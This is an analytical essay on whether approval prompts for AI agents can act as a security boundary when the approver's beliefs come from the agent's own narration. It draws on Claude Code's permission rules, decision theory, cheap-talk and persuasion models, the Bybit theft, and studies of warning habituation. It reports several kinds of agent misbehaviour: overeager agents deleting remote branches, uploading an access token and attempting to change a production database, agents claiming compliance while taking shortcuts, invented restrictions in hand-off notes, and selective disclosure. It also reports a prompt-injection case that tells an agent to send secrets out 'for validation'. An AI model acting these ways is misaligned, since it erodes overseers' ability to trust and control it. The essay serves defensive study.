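# Approval prompts as a security boundary when the approver's beliefs come from the agent

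## What an approval prompt is and what a security boundary requires

An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Windows, for example, displays one when a program needs permission to change the system. An AI agent here means a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or an email account. Because an agent can delete files or send messages in its user's name, many products make it pause for approval before a step that could do harm. The approver is the person or second model that answers the prompt.

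The approver usually knows less than the agent. The agent has read the files, run the earlier commands and formed a view of what the next step will do, and the approver learns much of this from the agent's narration, meaning its description of the action and its reasons for it. A mistaken or hijacked agent can therefore shape the decision that is supposed to restrain it. An outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or email to get the agent to follow them instead of the user's. This is possible because language models receive their instructions and the material they read as the same kind of text.

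### One tool call, from proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a project's tests run slowly. The agent finds a large database, concludes that it is a leftover test copy, and tries to delete it. The model only produces text, so it cannot delete the database itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which specifies one action and its exact arguments, in this case the name of the shell tool and the command to run. The program around the model reads the call and determines what happens to it. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is detailed enough to trace the call from start to finish.

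Hooks, which come first, are small programs that the user or the user's organisation has installed outside the model. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook receives the tool's name and exact input before the tool runs, and it can block the call. Anthropic's guide for developers explains that a hook's "allow" does not override the user's deny and ask rules. On most systems, a hook that crashes or has a mistyped file path does not stop the call unless the user has set an option to make it do so.

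The permission rules, which name tools or command patterns, apply next. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and Anthropic specifies that the first match decides, however specific the other rules are. Docker's *Permissions* gives a different order for Docker's own agent, with allow rules checked before ask rules. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would therefore run without a prompt in Docker's agent, while Claude Code would stop and ask.

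If no rule settles the call, the session's permission mode does. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, the person must approve most shell commands, file edits and network use. Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits in the working directory, with some exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to a second model, the classifier. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, so for a user who has changed no settings, the approver is now usually a model. Claude Code resumes ordinary prompting only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas by default it does not block an action when a hook is broken.

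Say the developer works in Manual mode and the prompt appears. The text then on the screen comes from several authors.

| Text on the screen | Who wrote it | Does the real action fix its content? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the agent wants to use the shell | Claude Code | Yes, the tool's name comes from the call |
| The command | The model | Yes, this is what the shell will receive |
| Short description: "Remove leftover test database" | The model | No |
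| Message in the chat: "This is a test copy, so deleting it is safe" | The model | No |
| Output of earlier commands, files and web pages | Whoever wrote the program, file or page, possibly an attacker | No |
| The choice of answers | Claude Code | Yes, each answer triggers a set behaviour |

An example of the first row, from older Anthropic documentation, is "Claude needs your permission to use Bash" (Bash is a common shell). The third row is easy to overlook because a description attached to a command looks like part of the program's own display. In *Inconsistent Hook Payload*, a user's bug report about Cursor, another coding tool, the chat shows the title "Run local test suite" for the command `bun test`. That title is presumably accurate, but the command would run the same way if it were not.

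The model wrote the command too, but unlike a description, the command cannot be false, because it is what will run. This holds only if the screen shows all of it and nothing changes it afterwards, which are separate engineering problems. Even from the full command, the developer cannot tell whether the database is a test copy. That the database is a test copy is a premise, a fact that must be true for the approval to be right, and the model is the only source for it on this screen.

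If the developer says yes, the command runs with whatever access the surrounding process has, and the agent reads the output. Some answers also affect later actions. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" lasts permanently for a shell command in that project, but only until the session ends for file edits. In newer versions, a shell prompt can also offer to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode, which changes who reviews the actions that follow.

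### Where these prompts appear

Coding agents also ask for approval in bulk. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches a task, writes a plan and asks the user to accept it. When accepting the plan, the user also chooses whether later edits will get individual prompts. Nearly everything the user reads at that point is the agent's narration, because the actions do not exist yet.

A browser agent's click is harder to judge than a command because its effect depends on the page behind it. The main danger is where the agent could send data, and Anthropic's default rules for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, reflect this when the classifier is the approver. They allow navigation to an address the user named or to a trusted internal site, and block browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to a different site.

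Operating systems ask users to approve programs. In Windows, a program that needs administrator rights must get the user's consent through a User Account Control prompt. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* notes one exception: a process started by an approved program inherits that program's rights, so one approval also covers whatever the program launches later.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found run-time approval in 15 of them (71%). Sixteen limited what the agent may reach, for example to permitted directories, and 14 had written policies. The survey counted no system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. That is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier does roughly this, and it does not reflect the present,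 when auto mode is the default. The count of 15 seems more reliable, but it shows only that a system has a prompt somewhere, not how often the prompt appears or what is on it.

Wang and colleagues also rate run-time approval as a strong guarantee, because every sensitive action waits for explicit human consent. They rate its demand on attention as high, and describe users who turn into "OK-button machines". The guarantee deserves scrutiny too, because a user can approve the deletion of a test database while the program deletes a live one, which the user never consented to.

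### What a security boundary promises

A security boundary is a barrier that must hold even when everything on its untrusted side is hostile. Microsoft's published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix define one as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The standard example is the boundary between the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and ordinary programs. Even a malicious program must not be able to tamper with the kernel. Microsoft names ten such boundaries and says it intends to fix any sufficiently severe flaw that breaks one. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft explicitly names it.

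User Account Control, one of the world's most widely seen consent dialogs, is not among the ten. Microsoft files it under defence in depth, the category for features that help but may have limitations by design, and says its goal is to prevent unwanted system-wide changes made without administrator consent. Microsoft lists "No" both for whether it intends to service the feature and for whether it pays a bounty for flaws, so it does not promise that the dialog will stop an attacker.

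The reasons are partly historical, as Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, recounted in January 2026. When Microsoft introduced the feature in Windows Vista, the limited user and the administrator were the same account with two sets of privileges, and a malicious program could exploit the files and settings they shared. Windows 7 then let selected Microsoft programs gain administrator rights without a prompt, so that users were interrupted less, and attackers found ways to misuse those programs. One public collection lists 81 techniques for bypassing the dialog. Microsoft has fixed some of them in major updates, but others still worked on the latest Windows 11.

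Microsoft designed a successor, administrator protection, which runs approved programs under a separate hidden account and removes the silent exceptions. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) called it a "new security boundary". Microsoft invited Project Zero's researcher to examine preview builds, and the researcher found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, all of which Microsoft fixed. Microsoft then disabled the feature because of a reliability problem, which Project Zero thought was unlikely to be related to these findings.

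Microsoft had changed its claim by the time it brought administrator protection back. *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), the release note for that update, states that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary" and that it hardens Windows against attacks of this type. The feature is off by default. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), the documentation page of the same date, still says that nobody can tamper with elevated sessions without proper authorisation, but its account of how the feature works no longer mentions a boundary. The release note gives no reason for the change. It seems that someone who finds a tenth bypass can no longer rely on Microsoft's policy to get it fixed.

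Google Project Zero's researcher had to work out what would count as a breach of the more ambitious version, and assumed that getting administrator rights without a prompt would count, while getting them after a prompt would not. On that reading, the boundary guarantees only that the prompt appears, not that the person understands what they are agreeing to. Project Zero also observes that what the prompt shows may not match the operation that follows.

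Approval prompts for agents can fail in the same two ways. An action may bypass the prompt, and the usual remedy is a limit at a lower level. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish two settings that users of coding agents tend to confuse: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The operating system enforces the first, even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. The University of Vermont makes a related point about Claude Code, whose permission rules operate inside the Claude Code process. Its built-in file tools and the programs that a shell command starts can reach the same files separately, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

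In the other, harder failure, the prompt appears on time, but the approver reads it and still approves an action that is not what it seems. A lower-level limit reduces the damage but cannot distinguish a mistaken approval from a sound one.

### Four reasons for a dangerous request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and wants to help but goes beyond what the user would allow. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An overeager agent can describe its command accurately and still be wrong that the user asked for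 it.

An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test one. The developer's database is an example if it turns out to be live. This kind of mistake can overlap with overeagerness. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. An approval prompt that called it "your job" would have presented the agent's guess as a fact.

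With prompt injection, someone does intend to deceive, but it need not be the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send a project's stored secrets to a web address "for validation". An agent that falls for this may sincerely tell the approver that it is carrying out a validation step. The deceit has to start with the agent only in the fourth case, a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, although it evaluates every model it releases for such misalignment.

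The real incidents that Anthropic lists all involved overeager agents: deleted remote branches, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. An approver watching for lies would probably have caught none of them, because nobody was lying. Approval prompts still need to meet the stricter standard of a security boundary, because an attacker who knows what the prompt displays can fit the story to it, while an honest error does not adapt to the safeguard. The approver also can't tell the two apart from the screen. "This is a test copy, so deleting it is safe" reads the same whether the agent has checked, guessed, been misled by a planted instruction or made it up. To serve as a security boundary, the prompt must hold even when that sentence is false.

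## Which beliefs an approval rests on and where they come from

Before approving the deletion of a database, a developer has to believe that the database is a test copy, that the command on the screen is the one that will run, that it will delete this database and nothing else, and that the deletion is part of the job the developer set. The approval is unsound if any of these beliefs is false.

A payment is a convenient example because the harm can be measured in money. Suppose a small company lets an agent handle its invoices. The agent reads the company's email, finds an invoice from a regular supplier and asks the owner to approve a transfer of $8,000.

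### Six premises of one payment

The owner needs to know exactly which action will run, including the amount and the account number. Software can copy both from the tool call, but some systems let the agent write the approval request, which can change the decision. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) asked 15 language models to approve an email with an extra recipient on blind copy. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, which left out that recipient, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card that software had generated from the tool call.

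An approver can know what action they are approving without knowing what it will do. A transfer is easy to understand once its details are on the screen, but a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script contains. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) treats this gap between a raw action and its meaning as the main technical obstacle to honest prompts. Even when a prompt shows the command beside the agent's description, as Claude Code's does, an approver who can't understand the command must rely on the description.

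The owner must also be right about the target, which here means that the account belongs to the supplier. The payment instruction doesn't establish this, because it would work the same way if the account belonged to a thief.

Whether the user asked for the action seems to be the only premise the owner can supply alone. Wang and colleagues argue that intent can only come from the user, but that prompts record it badly. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files an agent may change, and "read the file and follow its instructions" gives authority to whoever wrote the file. In a long task, the agent may also have written part of the record. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the notes that agents write when they hand over a task, and found restrictions that had no basis in what the user said. In 1,862 matched pairs of runs, such restrictions appeared in 94 runs under the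 original standing instructions and in 32 after the researchers changed a sentence about approval. Of the 95 cases they traced under the original wording, 76 began as the agent's own guesses. An invented restriction is less dangerous than an invented permission, but a reader of the notes could mistake either for the user's wish.

An approval also rests on beliefs about which earlier steps supplied the action's inputs. The payment is probably fine if the account number came from the signed contract, but the owner should worry if it came from an email this morning announcing new bank details, even though the payment instruction is identical. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a reviewer has to know what the user allowed, what is about to happen and how earlier steps connect the two. By its account, conventional prompts show only part of what is about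 to happen and neither of the other two. A chronological log contains all three, but the reader has to piece them together.

It may be safer for the owner to hold the payment for a day and phone the supplier on a number already on file.

Who supplies each premise depends on the kind of product. The table gives the usual source in each case.

| Premise | Coding agent | Browser agent | Phone permission dialog |
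|---|---|---|---|
| Which action will run | The program, which displays the model's command | The browser software for the address; often the agent for the purpose of a click | The operating system, which names the app and the type of access |
| What it will do | The approver's own reading of the command, or the agent's description | The website's labels and the agent's description | The operating system in general terms; the app's developer for the purpose |
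| What is true of its target | The agent | The website and the agent | The user's knowledge of the app |
| Whether the user asked for it | The user's memory, and the agent's account of the task | The user's memory, and the agent's account of the task | The user, who has often just tapped the feature that needs access |
| What earlier steps fed it | The agent, or a log if the approver reads it | The agent, or the browsing history | Nobody |
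| Whether a safer way exists | The agent | The agent | The operating system, which may offer one-time or limited access |

When an agent uses a browser, the website becomes a second source of information that the approver cannot trust. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, lists access to a new website among the actions that need approval. The approver can judge the site's address but does not know what the agent will do there.

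The phone dialog depends least on the party asking for permission, because the operating system writes most of it. This is possible because the user has an easier decision to make. The user decides only whether an app may use the camera, not what the app may do with each picture.

### When the owner should approve

Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, given everything the approver knows. Let L be the loss if it is harmful and B the benefit if it is not, with refusal counting as zero. The approver should say yes if

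p × L < (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p < B / (B + L). If the loss is 50 times the benefit, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%.

This limit is hard to meet when several premises must all be true. Suppose a payment does harm whenever the owner is wrong about the action, its effect, its target, the request or the earlier steps, and that these errors are independent. An owner who is 95% sure of each premise still faces a 23% chance that at least one is false. To keep that chance under 2%, the owner must be about 99.6% sure of each. The premise about a safer way affects B, because B measures how much approving adds over the next best option. If a phone call and a day's delay would achieve nearly the same result, B is small and the limit on p is stricter.

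*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent deciding whether to consult a person. The agent should act alone only if its confidence is at least 1 − (loss from asking / loss from an error), which is 98% if an error is 50 times as bad as an interruption. The rule assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, and the paper proves that any systematic bias in it raises the expected loss. An overconfident agent that decides when to ask can therefore do damage before anybody sees a prompt.

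### What the agent's message adds

Bayes' rule determines how much a message should change p. It is simplest with odds, where a 1% chance of harm is odds of 1 to 99:

odds of harm after the message = odds before × P(message if harmful) / P(message if harmless)

Suppose the agent writes, "Routine payment to a regular supplier, details checked." An agent with a genuine invoice would write this, but so would an agent that believed a forged invoice, or a hijacked agent trying to get a payment approved. If the message is equally likely whether the request is harmless or harmful, the fraction equals 1 and reading the message doesn't change the owner's odds. More detail or better prose makes no difference if the agent would produce it either way. The message can even be true 99% of the time and still be useless, because the owner already knew that 99% of requests were harmless.

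Suppose 1% of 10,000 such payments are harmful, and each harmful payment loses 50 units for every unit a harmless one gains. The 1% is an assumption, though a low figure is reasonable for ordinary use. OpenAI found too few of the rarer dangerous scenarios in its internal coding traffic to test a reviewer on, so it added synthetic cases. A 1% risk is below the 2% limit, so an owner who has only the agent's message should approve everything. The 9,900 harmless payments gain 9,900 units and the 100 harmful ones lose 5,000, for a net gain of 4,900.

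Suppose the owner adds an independent premise check, which tests a premise against a source the agent did not write and cannot alter. It could compare the account number with the company's supplier records, for example. A later section covers ways of doing this. Say the check flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones.

| Result of the check | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Probability of harm |
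|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15.4% |
| No flag | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.11% |
| All requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

The probability that a request is dangerous is far above the 2% limit if the request is flagged and far below it otherwise. An owner who refuses only the flagged requests has a catch rate (the share of dangerous requests refused) of 90% and a false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests refused) of 5%. This raises the total from 4,900 units to 8,905. Perfect knowledge would raise it to 9,900, so the imperfect check achieves about 80% of the possible gain. The gain averages about 0.4 units per request, so the check is worth running if it uses less than that.

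Even so, about 85% of the flags are false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that an intrusion detector needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If one payment in 10,000 were harmful, a flag from the same check would raise the probability of harm to only 0.18%, and the owner should still pay. With these error rates and stakes, the check affects the decision only if between about 0.11% and 16% of requests are harmful.

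These figures describe normal operation, but a security boundary also has to hold during an attack. If someone hijacks the agent, the share of harmful requests may rise far above 1%, and the owner has no way of knowing that it has changed. An attacker can also look for the kind of payment that the check misses, so a 90% catch rate on past fraud is weak evidence of how well the check will catch fraud designed to evade it.

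### Asking again, and asking someone else who read the same thing

An uneasy owner may ask the agent whether the account number is right. If the agent would answer "yes, I checked" whether the number is right or wrong, the fraction is 1 again and the probability of harm stays at 1%. Asking helps only if the agent then checks a new source and the owner can see what that source contains.

Agents make this mistake too. Kodathala and colleagues describe two cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person requesting the reset, who was not the owner. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email, then tried to verify the owner's chat account by messaging that same account, which an attacker might have controlled.

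A second model that reads the agent's explanation and rates its plausibility has the same limit. For a given explanation, the rating does not depend on whether the payment is harmful, so the owner learns nothing from it that they could not learn by reading the explanation carefully. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a message cannot add information about the world that the message lacked.

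In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) applied this result to agents' reports of their own work. Agents received instructions about procedure, such as opening each file individually, and often agreed but then took a shortcut. Nine people read only the agents' text and judged which sessions had complied. Their majority verdict identified none of the 15 that had. Six language models got 40% to 53% right on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three categories. Scoring the record of tool calls was at least 95% accurate.

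The inequality rules out recovering only what the text does not contain. This is weaker than Shin's suggestion that no reader, human or model, can reliably recover the gap from words alone, because a text can contain clues, and the models did somewhat better than chance. The human readers were also few and not experts. A second reader can help an owner who reads carelessly, for example by noticing that the amount in the explanation does not match the invoice, but cannot expose a false story that is consistent.

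Counting a repeated check as new evidence badly distorts the estimated risk. Suppose the owner runs the supplier check twice on the same data and treats the results as independent. If neither run raises a flag, the owner will put the risk at 0.01%, when it is still 0.11%. If both runs do, the owner will put it at 77%, when it is still 15%.

Different language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent models, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither panel was approving actions under attack, where the effective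 number could be lower still because an attacker would target the shared errors. Wang and colleagues add that text which hijacks the agent may also hijack a model that judges it.

### Three signers and one display

In the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, several approvals failed together because they depended on one source. On 21 February 2025, Bybit was making a scheduled transfer from a wallet it kept offline. The wallet required at least three people to approve a transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). Bybit (2025) reported that attackers had masked the signing interface. The signers saw what looked like a legitimate transaction but approved a different one, which sent more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token, worth over $1.5 billion, to an unknown address (Bybit, 2025).

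The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean activity it calls TraderTraitor. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record until October 2026, when hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026).

The Bybit signers were in the same position as an approver who relies on a hijacked AI agent, although no AI agent was describing the transaction to them. A false display misled all of them about which action would run. Requiring three signatures protects well against one careless or dishonest signer. If each signer independently missed one bad transaction in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But the Bybit signers' errors had the same cause, so their three signatures gave little more protection than one.

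The signers had another source to consult, their separate hardware device, but Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they did not verify the full details on it. A check that is independent of the display can also fail to test the false premise. Bybit had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point explains in the same article that such systems often look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction can appear normal if the attacker gained access through deception.

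### Cheap talk

The calculation so far takes the agent's habits as given. Economists have also studied what a sender will say when it has its own preferences and the receiver knows this. An agent's narration closely fits the definition of cheap talk, which is communication that costs nothing, commits the sender to nothing and carries no penalty for lying.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a better-informed sender whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's can credibly report only the range in which the truth falls. Suppose an agent knows what share of a company's files it needs for a task, any share being equally likely. The user wants to grant exactly that share, and the agent would like 12 percentage points more. If the user believed precise figures, the agent would inflate them, so precise figures cannot stay credible. But the agent can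 credibly report whether it needs less or more than 26%. The user then grants the middle of the reported range, 13% or 63%. An agent that needs 20% would like 32%, which is closer to 13% than to 63%, so it has no reason to lie.

The number of ranges the agent can credibly distinguish falls as its aims diverge from the user's. If b is the extra share the agent wants, the maximum is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up. That gives seven ranges when b is 0.01, two when b is 0.12, and one when b is 0.25 or more. With one range, the message carries no information, which economists call babbling.

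A hijacked agent at a yes-or-no prompt is an extreme case because it tries to get approval whatever the truth is. If a particular wording made approval more likely, the agent would use it for harmful requests too, until the wording no longer distinguished them from harmless ones. The approver would then be left with their prior belief about whether the request is harmful, as with the message about the supplier.

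Most agents are not hijacked, and current models reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's role and told them how their aims differed from the receiver's. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. An ordinary agent's narration is therefore probably at least somewhat informative.

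Its value to a real approver is less clear. The receiver in that study was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages, whereas a person at an approval prompt doesn't know the bias. The researchers also told the models how many ranges the theory predicts. The reasoning models then stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, so at least some of them can be strategically vague when the prompt steers them that way, and an injected instruction could steer them the same way.

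Human receivers also depart from the theory. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises laboratory work in which people gave biased messages too much weight or discounted information too heavily. A later section covers how stated reasons affect people who approve agents' actions.

### Persuasion without a false statement

An agent can also win approval without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The numbers in that example also apply to an agent that proposes changes to a payroll system.

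Suppose only 30% of the proposed changes are safe, and a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal. The user should then approve any change that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The user would refuse everything without further information, and would approve only the safe 30% with full information. Now suppose the agent picks a set of tests that every safe change passes, but that three in seven unsafe changes also pass. Of 100 changes, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass, so a change that passes is 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the user to approve all 60. This happens even though every test result is genuine, and even if the user knows why the agent chose those tests.

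With the tests, the user correctly approves the 30 safe changes that pass and correctly refuses the 40 unsafe ones that fail, which makes 70 right decisions out of 100. Refusing everything would also have been right 70 times, so the tests don't improve the user's accuracy.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a larger version, in which a person guesses many yes-or-no facts and an AI's goal is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. When the AI communicates in the way that best serves this goal, the person does at most 1.5 times as well as by guessing from the prior alone. If the facts are independent, the person does no better at all.

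The 60% figure depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong approval does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the user needs to be about 98% sure, and the same trick raises approvals only from 30% to 30.6%. In the supplier example, the owner already approves by default, so the agent does not need to persuade them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender benefits only if the receiver would not otherwise take the sender's preferred action.

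Some of the model's assumptions fit agents well, since an agent often chooses which tests to run, which files to open and what to mention. The assumption that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result holds only where software runs the tests and displays all the output. It fails if the agent summarises the results, or reruns a test until it passes and reports only the last run. The approver also usually does not know how the agent selected its evidence.

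Researchers also disagree about whether an agent can commit itself to a way of reporting, as the prosecutor does. Hasani Balyani and colleagues think it cannot, because a model writes its message after seeing the facts, so they prefer cheap talk. Shin prefers persuasion, arguing that training shapes in advance how a model reports and rewards text that people find convincing. Shin's argument seems reasonable for an agent working normally but is much weaker for a hijacked one. An injected instruction can replace the reporting habits that training produced, so cheap talk is then the safer assumption.

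Making the agent's claims verifiable stops some of this, but the agent can still choose which facts to report. *Verification Required* (2026) studied models that tried to persuade other models. An enforced disclosure rule largely stopped them from fabricating, but they began revealing only the favourable facts. The owner of the small company can guard against this by deciding in advance what every payment request must contain, including where the account number came from.

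## How often people notice a dangerous request

A payment request that lists where the account number came from protects the owner only if the owner reads it. Suppose nobody is deceiving the approver, the screen shows the whole dangerous action, and the approver knows enough to recognise it. The share of dangerous requests the approver catches under these conditions is probably the most they could catch if the agent also misdescribed its actions.

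People seem to notice few of the dangerous requests that coding agents make. In an experiment, 1,053 testers refused about one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Older research on phone permissions and browser warnings helps explain why, although most people obeyed some of the warnings studied.

### Permission screens and browser warnings

In 2011, an Android user who pressed "Download" saw a page listing the permissions the app requested, such as reading text messages, and could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users about their last installation. They also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people in the laboratory analysis, ten did not know that the page listed permissions.

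Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, so reading the page would not have been enough for most users. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when an app's permissions had made them cancel an installation. Three participants said they used to look at the page but had stopped. They had seen it many times, because about 90% of apps asked for at least one permission.

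Habits can also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in 12 versions. Users were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, which most people have learned to click through. Fewer users consented when the wording was polite or the buttons made the choice look voluntary. An agent's prompts resemble one another far more closely than a privacy dialog resembles a licence, so users probably respond to a dangerous prompt with whatever habit they formed on the harmless ones.

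*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how consenting Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million browser warnings. The table gives the share that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site distributes malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site imitates another to steal passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
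| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them, which is well above both rates measured in the field. At least three in four people who saw malware or phishing warnings did not click through.

The most likely explanation is that seeing a malware or phishing warning was itself better evidence of danger than seeing an SSL warning. Both browsers displayed malware and phishing warnings only for sites on a Google list with a negligible rate of false alarms. SSL warnings also appeared when a harmless site had a badly configured server. An earlier study that Akhawe and Felt cite found such faults at 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL. An agent's approval prompt is even weaker evidence, because it usually appears when an action belongs to a broad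 category, such as shell commands, and nearly all shell commands are harmless.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether extra clicks make people reconsider. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as necessary. But in *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomised the design of cookie banners and found that putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people's choices. Both findings can be right, because someone who wants to reach a website will tolerate another click, while few people care that much about cookies. A developer who wants a task finished is more like the person trying to reach a website, so a second "Are you sure?" may achieve little.

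### Repetition, rare danger and competing goals

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, starts very early with security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional MRI and found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and kept falling after that. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that the pattern held across a five-day working week.

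*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed. The decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. This is better evidence than a brain scan, which cannot show that anybody made a worse decision, since a familiar picture may just take less effort to process.

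The catch rate can fall within minutes. In an online experiment reported in *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier study in which people had to answer "yes" to as many pop-ups as they could in a limited time. After some routine pop-ups, one appeared with an instruction to choose "no". Of those who had seen one routine pop-up, 28 of 99 (28%) obeyed, compared with 23 of 104 (22%) after three and 14 of 94 (15%) after twenty.

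Busse and colleagues also tested a remedy from the earlier study. People had to sweep the mouse across the key line before they could answer "yes", which raised the three shares to 55%, 44% and 37%. In the earlier study, the share with this remedy stayed between 55% and 58% however many pop-ups came first, so the remedy seems to wear off more than its inventors found.

Dangerous requests also become rarer as routine prompts accumulate, so it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of rarity. In their main study, with 1,236 participants, Busse and colleagues asked people to accept messages signed by a university and refuse those from an unknown sender. Without the mouse sweep, people who started with twenty routine messages chose wrongly 16 percentage points more often than people who started with one. But only about one in twenty of the messages the first group saw was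 bad, compared with about half for the second group.

The rarity of dangerous requests would matter even to an approver who never got tired. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. The approver then spends nearly three hours reading prompts for every dangerous one that appears. Skimming is reasonable if the typical mistake takes an hour to repair from a backup, but not if the agent can reach a live database that has no backup or if an attacker has hijacked the agent.

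The approver usually has something else to do. The participants in the pop-up study had orders to say "yes" quickly, which may be why most of them missed the instruction after a single routine pop-up. Android users had already decided to install the app. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and heard the same. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster. Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and deciding to read nothing.

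### A dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of people approving a coding agent's requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

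The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 of the commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
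|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

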